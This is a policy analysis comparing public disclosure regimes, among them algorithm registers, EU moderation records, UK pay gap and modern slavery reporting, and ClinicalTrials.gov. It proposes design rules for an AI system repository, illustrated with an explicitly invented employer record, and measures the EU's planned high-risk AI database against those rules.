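| American government inventories | Each agency | Central lists | Systems | Central offices, sometimes outside auditors | 198 of 204 California bodies replied (2024) | Reporters, auditors, legislators, researchers | Accuracy |
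| British, Dutch and Australian registers and statements | Mostly each public body | Central registers, but agency websites in Australia | Systems | Central teams, to a limited extent | 39 of 84 Dutch tax authority algorithms (2025) | | Use |
| Freedom of information requests | The law, but agencies claim exemptions | Sent to the requester | Either | Appeal bodies, courts | 12.1% of processed federal requests granted in full (fiscal 2024, all subjects) | The requester | Production |
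| EU moderation records | The law | Central database | Outcomes | European Commission, researchers | 625 million records for 794 million reported decisions (eight platforms, second half of 2025) | Academics | Accuracy |
| Company filings | The law for filing, the company for AI content | Central database | Both | SEC, shareholders' lawyers | 43% of annual reports for 2024 mention AI as a risk | Investors and their software | Use of the AI warnings |
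| Federal self-driving crash reports | The regulator, which names the companies | Central files | Outcomes | NHTSA | | NHTSA, safety researchers | Use by outsiders, who lack mileage |
| AI developers' documents | The law, with no public list of who is covered | Developers' websites | Systems | EU AI Office, California attorney general | 39 of 59 EU summaries (August 2026) | Researchers, lawyers, watchdog groups | Use |

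The production figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The EU figure adds up the decisions platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms. It is probably too high, because Facebook filed more records than the number of decisions it reported, and the extra records offset some of those missing at other platforms. The figure for company filings isn't a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many companies should have mentioned AI.

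### Five explanations

New York's hiring audits best fit the explanation that organizations disclose less when they can decide whether a requirement applies to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Company filings fit this explanation worst. Each company judges whether AI is important enough to mention, but many mention it anyway because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk. Discretion seems to reduce disclosure mainly when disclosing is riskier for the organization than staying silent.

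Enforcement may get disclosures published, but it doesn't make them useful. The best evidence that it affects publication comes from the EU's training-data summaries. The number that researchers had found rose from five to 39 as fines approached, though the fines weren't the only reason. The Dutch register is the hardest case to explain by enforcement, because it grew to 1,450 entries without a legal duty or a penalty. But the watchdogs and supervisors Nieuwenhuizen interviewed didn't find registers useful.

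The EU moderation database was easy to study because it holds platforms' disclosures in one place. Researchers checked eight platforms with one program, while six people needed hundreds of hours to collect New York's audits. The clearest exception is Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, which journalists tested thoroughly using files the city had sent to a single newsroom. A central collection helps people compare many organisations but matters less to someone investigating one system.

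The crash reports best support the idea that disclosures are used when they report outcomes, because they led to investigations and recalls. Company filings again fit the explanation worst, because their risk factors describe what might go wrong, yet changes to that section predicted share prices better than changes elsewhere in the report. New York's impact ratios are also outcome data, but nobody can use them if employers don't publish them.

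The last explanation, that disclosures are used when an intermediary has a reason to read them, fits company filings best, because investors can make money from what they find. It fits the EU moderation database worst. Academics had a reason to read the records and showed that X's labels were implausible, but a year later X still marked 99 percent of its decisions as purely manual. The explanation also risks being circular, because it is easy to think of a motive for readers once they have appeared. A fair test would be to predict, before a disclosure is published, who will read it.

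Eight hand-picked cases can't show which of these five explanations is right. If each explanation depends on a feature that a regime either has or lacks, there are 32 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. The crash reports have all five features, so their success supports every explanation equally: the regulator names the companies, it can fine them, it publishes the files centrally, the files record outcomes, and its staff are paid to read them. The selection also favours regimes that somebody had already studied, so it probably leaves out disclosures that nobody looked at.

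### Pay gaps and modern slavery

Two British laws unrelated to algorithms allow a closer comparison. Both require large employers to publish information every year, but only one has required precise figures, and only that one has had a regulator that follows up on missing reports.

Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish their gender pay gap on their own websites and on a government site, the Gender pay gap service. They report the mean and median gaps in hourly pay and bonuses, the shares of men and women who get a bonus, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The service's page for one employer, *The Commission for Equality and Human Rights*, shows a median gap of 0.0 percent for 2025–26 and that women hold 65 percent of the jobs in the best-paid quarter.

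The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The law doesn't prescribe topics, and a company may state that it has taken no steps. The government opened a central registry in 2021, but companies don't have to use it.

Nearly all UK employers that must report their gender pay gap do so. Of about 11,000 employers, 10,650 had reported by the 2025 deadline, or roughly 97 percent (HRreview, *Gender pay gap 'largely unchanged' as most UK employers report disparities*). The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), announced in November 2025 that the figure had reached 100 percent (*Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25*, 2025).

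An independent review for the UK government estimated that around 40 percent of eligible companies were not complying at all with the Modern Slavery Act (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK govt. publishes independent review of Modern Slavery Act*, 2019). The centre, a nonprofit that collected statements itself before the official registry existed, reported the same figure after five years and more than 16,000 statements (*UK Modern Slavery Act*). Very large companies do better. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees corporate reporting, found no statement from one in ten of 100 major companies (The CFO, *Modern slavery “still not a mainstream concern” for UK companies, watchdog says*). But most of the statements it did find lacked a clear focus, and many contained boilerplate (Personnel Today).

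No reliable newer rate exists because the official figures are inconsistent. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), an impact assessment, puts the number of organisations under the duty at around 22,000. In December 2026, the Home Office's *Data about the modern slavery statement registry* listed 32,576 organisations that said they had to publish for 2026, or 148 percent of that total. The registry seems to sort all 34,410 registered organisations into "must" or "voluntary" for every year from 2020 to 2027, so its figure isn't a count of statements due or received. Parent companies can also file one statement for a whole group.

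Group statements also make violations harder to spot. As with null compliance, a company with no statement under its own name may still have obeyed the law. In September 2018 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre contacted 6,200 companies that met the criteria of the Modern Slavery Act. More than 1,700 replied, and nearly 700 of those said a group statement covered them, according to the Centre's report *The Modern Slavery Act turns four today*.

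### Warning letters without fines

Neither the gender pay gap rules nor the modern slavery rules seem to have led to any fines, so fines don't explain the difference in compliance. Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026) uses EHRC records obtained through a freedom of information request. The regulator sent 1,886 warning notices for the reporting years 2023 to 2025 but opened no investigations, obtained no court orders and issued no fines. The law firm doubts that the regulator has the legal power to enforce the reporting duty. DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026) finds no enforcement action under the modern slavery rules.

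The EHRC does follow up missing pay reports, though. It issued 625 warning notices in 2025 but announced that ten employers had missed that year's deadline, probably counting only those that still hadn't reported by September. It wrote to their chief executives, and each employer then either reported or turned out to be outside the rule. No regulator has resolved the missing hiring audits in New York this way.

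Some evidence suggests that contact from a regulator also improves modern slavery statements. Carle and Brewer, in *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, reviewed more than 30,000 registry entries from 2020 to 2022 and found that companies had more robust policies after a regulator contacted them. The companies may have been improving anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with companies that nobody contacted would be.

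Precise figures are also easier to check. If women hold half the jobs in every quarter of the pay scale, the middle man and the middle woman both sit near the middle of the scale, so a reported median gap of 30 percent is almost certainly wrong. Lewis Silkin understands that the EHRC looks for contradictions of this kind. In 2025 the EHRC wrote to 42 employers about accuracy, less than 0.4 percent of those that report. A program can't test a vague paragraph about supply chains in the same way, and may not even find it. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Dame Sara Thornton publishes IASC study* reported that only 45 percent of 150 registry entries from 2021 linked directly to the company's statement.

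The comparison still can't isolate the effect of precision or of enforcement. An employer can calculate a pay gap from its own payroll, but has to investigate suppliers, often abroad, to learn about forced labour. Newspapers also cover the pay figures every year.

The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill may provide a better test. It would require modern slavery statements to cover six topics, set a deadline for them, require companies to file them centrally, and introduce penalties of up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The House of Lords received the bill on November 18, 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). If it passes, researchers can compare statements from before and after, although they will struggle to separate the effects of changes made at the same time.

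### What pay reporting did to pay

Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, estimated the effect of the pay duty by measuring how the gap between men's and women's pay changed after 2018 in firms just above the threshold of 250 employees, then subtracting the change in firms just below it. They used data on employees of firms with 200 to 300 staff, from a government survey of 1 percent of the workforce from 2013 to 2021. They classified each firm by its size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rule, so that firms could not affect the result by staying small.

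Before the rule, women in the larger firms earned 16 percent less per hour than men. Reporting narrowed the gap by about 3 percentage points, or 19 percent of its original size. It did so by slowing the growth of men's pay, which wasn't cut but fell 2.9 percent behind that of men in the smaller firms. Women's pay didn't measurably rise. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the law was meant to make pay more equal or to make women better off.

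The estimate follows people who stayed at the same firm. When Blundell and colleagues also included hiring and departures, the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The result also comes from firms near the threshold and may not hold for a bank with 50,000 staff. Readers of the government site would have seen little change, since the average median gap there was 12 percent in the first year and between 12 and 13 percent afterwards. Those averages cover employers of every size above the threshold and can't show what would have happened without the rule.

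The evidence here includes no similar study of modern slavery statements. Parliament's human rights committee concluded in July 2025 that the statements were "not effectively motivating companies to address forced labour", according to Gibson Dunn's *UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Publishes Report on Forced Labour*. This conclusion is an informed judgment rather than a measurement of the statements' effect.

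### Evidence for a disciplining effect

To show that a disclosure duty disciplines organisations even without readers, a researcher would have to find that disclosers changed their conduct, that similar organisations without the duty didn't, and that outside scrutiny wasn't the cause. The British pay study provides good evidence on the first two points but not on the third. In surveys from 2018 and 2019, firms that published larger gaps had worse reputations among women and among employees. Firms that had spent more on advertising before the rule also seem to have reduced their gaps more. Blundell and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it points to firms that cared what others thought of them.

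Having to calculate the figure may also have mattered. In a survey of 855 firms before the rule, only a third had ever calculated their gender pay gap, so many managers probably learned something new. If learning the figure were enough, rules that make firms report pay gaps only to their own staff should work too. In studies cited by Blundell and colleagues, a Danish rule of this kind slowed the growth of men's pay, but an Austrian one had no effect on pay.

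The evidence on algorithm disclosures is much thinner. Some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools after the law passed, and interviews about the Dutch registers suggested a "potential" effect. American agencies retired a few AI uses around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, but those retirements may have had nothing to do with disclosure. None of this evidence includes a comparison group.

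The pay study would be hard to repeat for algorithms. Blundell and colleagues could use a survey that records wages whether or not a firm has to publish its pay gap. Nobody seems to collect similar data on how often hiring software or welfare algorithms make mistakes in organisations with no duty to disclose. Comparing Dutch municipalities that joined the register early with those that joined late would have the same problem, because researchers would need to find out what each one did with its algorithms before it joined.

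## How to build an AI repository that researchers would use

A public repository could supply some of the evidence that such comparisons lack, if its designers first work out what researchers will want from it. Researchers who studied the eight regimes repeatedly faced the same four questions, and answering each one requires particular data fields.

| Question | What the repository must hold |
|---|---|
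| Which bodies use this system? | A number for each organisation and system, the supplier, and the dates of use |
| What changed between versions? | A version number, a dated note of each change, and every earlier entry |
| Does stated practice match outcomes? | The organisation's account of how it uses the system, and counts of what happened, with totals |
| Who has not filed? | A list of the bodies that must file, the deadline, and the date of each filing |

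### A list of who must file

The last question is the hardest, because the operator needs a list of covered bodies before any of them files. A government can list its own agencies. For private employers, lawmakers could cover all those above a certain size, as Britain does for pay gap reporting, and take the names from tax records. Each body on the list would then file either a record or a negative declaration, which would remove most null compliance.

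Some bodies will wrongly declare that they have nothing to report, as California's agencies did. Declarations are easier to test if they must state facts instead of a legal conclusion. An employer in New York can decide privately that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its recruiters. It would have less room to avoid disclosure if it had to state whether any software scores, ranks or filters applicants, and how many of the ranked applications a person opened. A named officer should sign the answers, with a penalty for false ones.

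If a software company has to name the customers that use its product, the repository's operator can check that list against the customers' own filings. Tax authorities do something similar when they match employers' wage reports against workers' tax returns.

All filings should go to one central repository that keeps its own copies. Links to each organisation's website aren't enough, because New York employers often replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address.

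### Records that a program can compare

Organisations, systems and versions each need a permanent number, because names change. Brookings lost track of federal AI uses that agencies had renamed. Company registration numbers would work for most organisations, but the repository's operator would have to issue numbers for systems and define what counts as a new version. A workable rule would be to start a new version whenever someone changes the model, the inputs or the score at which the system flags a person. An employer may not hear about every update to software it rents, so the supplier should file the version history once and its customers should link to it.

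Each record needs both structured fields (numbers, dates and choices from a list) and free text. Structured fields let a program sort thousands of records. Researchers also need the free text because it can show that somebody chose the wrong option. For example, it revealed that Amazon had filed decisions based on German law as breaches of its own terms. Developers won't converge on a common format by themselves. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of AI models on the Hugging Face platform, which found that only 44.2 percent had a model card, the usual form of documentation, and that the cards followed no consistent structure.

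The operator should keep every dated version of a record, because a change in wording can be the most informative part, as it was in company filings. A correction should carry the same record number as the original, to avoid duplicates like those in the crash reports. If a court orders the operator to remove a passage, the operator should replace it with a note giving the date and reason.

Anyone should be able to download the whole collection as one file. A collection of 20,000 records with ten versions each, at 5 kilobytes a version, would take up one gigabyte. That fits on an ordinary laptop, so the operator would have no reason to limit queries to 1,000 rows, as the EU's moderation database does.

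### Outcomes, checks and logs

Outcome data need denominators. A report that a fraud model wrongly flagged 50 people means little unless it also gives the number the model scored, the number it flagged and the number staff investigated. Ideally the agency would report the same figures for people staff picked without the model, so that researchers could make comparisons like the one between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

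Inspectors should also check a random sample of filings, including declarations that a body has no system. Suppose 400 bodies make that declaration and 20 of them are wrong. An inspector who checks 60 of the 400 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. If all 60 are true, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the declarations are false. New York's department couldn't make an estimate like this, because it reviewed only companies that had already posted an audit.

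Finally, the operator should publish usage logs, as the SEC does for EDGAR. Monthly view counts for each record would be enough, with views by known bots counted separately. The logs shouldn't include IP addresses. The operator should also wait a few months before releasing them, because a sudden rise in views could warn a company that a journalist is looking into it.

### One invented record

Harbour Foods is an invented employer that ranks job applicants with SiftRank, an invented tool. On October 15, 2026, it files this record:

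| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Harbour Foods, no. 00417 |
| System and supplier | SiftRank, no. S-2208, Calder Software |
| Version | 3.2, in use since July 1, 2026 (replaced 3.1) |
| Change | The score no longer counts gaps in employment |
| Function (from a list) | Ranks applicants |
| Stated practice (free text) | "Recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor." |
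| Signed by | Head of recruitment |

The record also includes counts for each version:

| | 3.1 (January to June) | 3.2 (July to September) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications ranked | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Applications a recruiter opened | 1,500 | 750 |
| Women ranked / interviewed | 2,400 / 120 | 1,200 / 78 |
| Men ranked / interviewed | 3,000 / 240 | 1,500 / 120 |
| Sex unknown, ranked / interviewed | 600 / 30 | 300 / 15 |

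To learn which employers use SiftRank, a researcher searches for its identifier, S-2208, and finds, say, 41 of them. If its vendor, Calder Software, has named 45 customers that the rule covers, four are missing from the repository.

The researcher can also compare the two versions of the software. Under version 3.1, Harbour Foods interviewed 5 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men, an impact ratio of 0.63. Under version 3.2, the rates were 6.5 and 8 percent, and the ratio rose to 0.81. The applicants may have changed along with the software, so one employer's figures can't show which caused the rise. If the ratio also rose at most of the other 40 employers when they switched versions, the software would be a much more likely explanation. The ratios are also somewhat uncertain because the sex of 300 people is unknown, and missing data caused the same problem in New York's audits.

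Recruiters opened only a quarter of the applications, according to the counts, although the company wrote that they read every one. There may be an innocent explanation, such as recruiters reading some applications outside the system, but an applicant's lawyer or a reporter could now ask about this specific discrepancy.

To find out who hasn't filed, a researcher needs the operator's list of everyone required to file, because no single record can show this. If 1,200 employers had to file by October 15 and 1,080 did, the operator can publish the names of the 120 that are late.

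### ClinicalTrials.gov

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's public database of medical studies, has had some of these features for years. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials (usually companies or universities) to register them near the start and submit the results within one year of completion. Because sponsors register these trials before anyone knows how they will turn out, outsiders can see when results are missing.

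The law covers only "a narrow subgroup of trials", according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. It leaves out the earliest trials of new drugs, for example. But coverage depends largely on facts that the registry records, such as a trial's phase and product type. Outsiders can therefore work out which results are due, which they can't do for New York's hiring audits.

Compliance started very low and has improved. Anderson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015 that 13 percent of 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 had results in the registry within a year, and 38 percent had them by September 2013. In a 2020 Lancet article, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 41 percent of 4,209 trials whose results were due by 2019 had reported on time, and 64 percent had reported at any point. In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration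 (FDA), which enforces the law, found that 29.6 percent of studies past their deadline had no results, so about 70 percent did (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers*, 2026). The three analyses selected trials differently, so the trend is approximate.

The FDA has had strong powers throughout and can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026). But on March 30, 2026, it was still asking for voluntary compliance, in messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with over 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026). Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* warns that the messages seem to have gone to sponsors who had validly certified a delay or whose results were still in quality review.

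Much of the pressure on sponsors to report overdue results has come from outsiders. The FDAAA TrialsTracker, which University of Oxford researchers built on the registry's downloadable data, lists overdue trials and names their sponsors. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, used the tracker to press 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors didn't improve and others got worse. The gain is small, and UAEM doesn't compare these sponsors with ones it didn't contact.

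Researchers also use the registry to find missing results. *Study*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes an analysis of 76 completed trials that followed a drug's approval. The registry had results for 58 of them. Nine more had results published elsewhere, and the other nine had none. The registry had results for 89 percent of the trials that tested whether a drug worked, but 65 percent of those that tested its safety.

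Altered results are harder to find, but the registry helps because it keeps earlier versions of each entry. Sponsors must state in advance what they will measure, so a researcher can compare that plan with the published article. Goldacre and colleagues did this in 2019 for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, using the registry or an earlier protocol. Of the 67 articles, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction, such as outcomes dropped or added without explanation.

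### What does not carry over to AI

Some of this success depends on features of medicine. Leading journals refuse to publish a trial that its sponsor didn't register before enrolling patients, so researchers have a career reason to register. Employers have no similar reason to register their hiring software. Ethics boards and drug regulators also know about most trials, so investigators can compare the registry with those bodies' records. But an agency may buy an AI system as a minor feature of a larger software package without telling anyone outside.

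A trial also ends, and its results become due on a known date. A welfare agency may use a model for ten years and update it every few months, so it would have to report outcomes at regular intervals. Finally, a trial normally has a comparison group, which an agency lacks if it uses its model on everyone.

AI rules could require an organisation to register a system before using it and to state what it will measure and when. Outsiders could later tell whether it had left out embarrassing figures.

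### The EU's database of high-risk AI

The EU is building a repository under the AI Act. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to register it before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems. Under *Article 71*, the European Commission runs the database, and most of the information must be public and "easily navigable and machine-readable".

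*Annex VIII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the original list of fields. The provider identifies itself and the system, describes its purpose, data and logic, and states whether it is still in use and in which countries. It also uploads the instructions for use. A public body using the system links to the provider's entry and summarises its own assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private employers don't have to register their use of a system.

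Providers can decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register the system, so the entry in effect declares that it isn't high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but lawmakers refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, deleted two fields from the entries for systems that providers consider exempt. Providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is available, though they still name the legal condition they rely on. The stated reason is lower compliance costs, but the saving must be small, because providers still have to write a full assessment and show it to the authorities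 on request. Without the summary, the public cannot judge whether the exemption is justified.

Under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open (text in SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration*). Even there, providers don't have to describe a system's data or logic. Systems that keep roads and water, gas or electricity supplies safe go into national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

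The start date for registration is unclear. The July amendments postponed the main requirements for systems on the high-risk list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. They didn't postpone Article 49, which requires registration, so companies may have had to register since August 2, 2026. But Henning (2026) reports in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission doesn't expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. A company could also argue that it has nothing to register yet, because lawmakers also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

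The database may also start without most of the systems now in use. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly. New copies of an exempt system are also exempt. But if public authorities use a system, they and its provider must comply by August 2, 2030.

Measured against the design rules above, the legal text does best on where to file and worst on outcomes:

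| Design rule | The planned EU database |
|---|---|
| Negative declarations | Only for listed systems that the provider considers exempt |
| One central address | Yes, except for infrastructure |
| Stable identifiers | A trade name or other clear reference for the system, but no required version number |
| Structured fields beside free text | Both, though purpose and logic are free text |
| Dated history without deletion | Providers must keep entries current, but Articles 49 and 71 don't require old versions to stay public |
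| Bulk access | Machine-readable, with no explicit right to download everything |
| Outcome data with denominators | None |
| Random checks | None in the registration rules |
| Published usage logs | None required |

If Harbour Foods were a European company, a researcher would find Calder Software's entry for SiftRank but not the employers that use it. The counts of women and men would also be missing, as would any list of providers that should have registered. The Commission decides the database's technical specifications, so it could fix some of this without new legislation by issuing permanent numbers, keeping old versions and offering a daily download. Outcome data would probably need a change in the law.

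### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Organisations will object to the staff time required. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 bodies, and 800 of them spend 15 minutes each on a negative declaration. The other 200 file two records each, at five hours a record, the top of the British estimate. The total is 2,200 hours, slightly more than one full-time job across all 1,000 organisations. This excludes the time needed to gather the facts and obtain approval, which can be much longer. Outcome counts take little work to produce if the software already logs outcomes, which tools that rank applications can usually do. They take much more if staff have to reconstruct them from paper files, so lawmakers could require new systems to keep such logs and give older ones more time.

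Trade secrets are a weaker objection to a record like the one for SiftRank, which contains no code, training data or weights. The record's most sensitive line is probably the note that the score no longer counts gaps in employment. Calder Software could instead write only that it had removed one input, and readers would still see that the ratio rose afterwards. Lawmakers should also state in advance which fields carry no promise of confidentiality, as NHTSA did for crash reports.

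The security objection is stronger for some systems than for others. If a benefits agency publishes the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, some claimants will avoid the pattern. That is a good reason to withhold the pattern, but not to hide the system's existence, its supplier or the number of people it wrongly flagged, since none of these would help someone cheat much.

Organisations can also manipulate what they disclose, as listed companies did when they cut the words that investors' programs counted. A repository that published one headline score per system would encourage the same behaviour. Raw counts are harder to manipulate because researchers can calculate several measures from them, and fixed reporting periods stop an organisation from choosing its best months. Inspectors would still have to compare some of the counts with internal logs, because organisations can invent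 counts too.

### Redaction, delay and vetted access

If an objection is justified, the operator can redact the information, release it later or show it only to approved people. The best choice depends on how long the information stays sensitive and who needs it.

Redaction is the simplest option, and it works for details that few researchers need, such as the settings of a security system. But organisations can easily overuse it, so each redaction should cover a single field and give a reason, as the British policy recommends. It should also expire unless the organisation renews it.

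Delay works better for information that becomes less sensitive with time. An agency could publish the inputs of a fraud model a year after retiring it, when cheats would gain little and researchers could still learn from its errors. But people the model wrongly flags need the information while the model is in use. Sponsors of drug trials can certify a delay in some cases. The confusion over the FDA's messages shows why the public record should clearly identify which delays are valid.

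Tiered access means the public sees the basic record, while vetted researchers can see more. It is the only one of the three that lets outsiders test a current system on sensitive data, such as individual welfare cases. For example, researchers could have tested Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model in a secure facility without taking the personal data away.

Vetting researchers is slow, and readers can't check findings based on restricted data, so at least one other team should be able to get the same data. Vetting also limits who can do the research. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act reserves internal platform data for people at research institutions, which would exclude many newsrooms, including the one that investigated Rotterdam. Applications should be decided by a regulator, not the organisation under study, within a fixed time and by criteria that journalists can meet.

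The EU's closed section has no tier for researchers. The amended AI Act does give more access to national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators. They can get documentation on AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market, if they need it for their work. They can investigate discrimination, but they would first have to know that a system exists, and they can't find out about police and border systems from the public database. The EU could therefore at least publish how many systems each country has in the closed section and their broad purposes.
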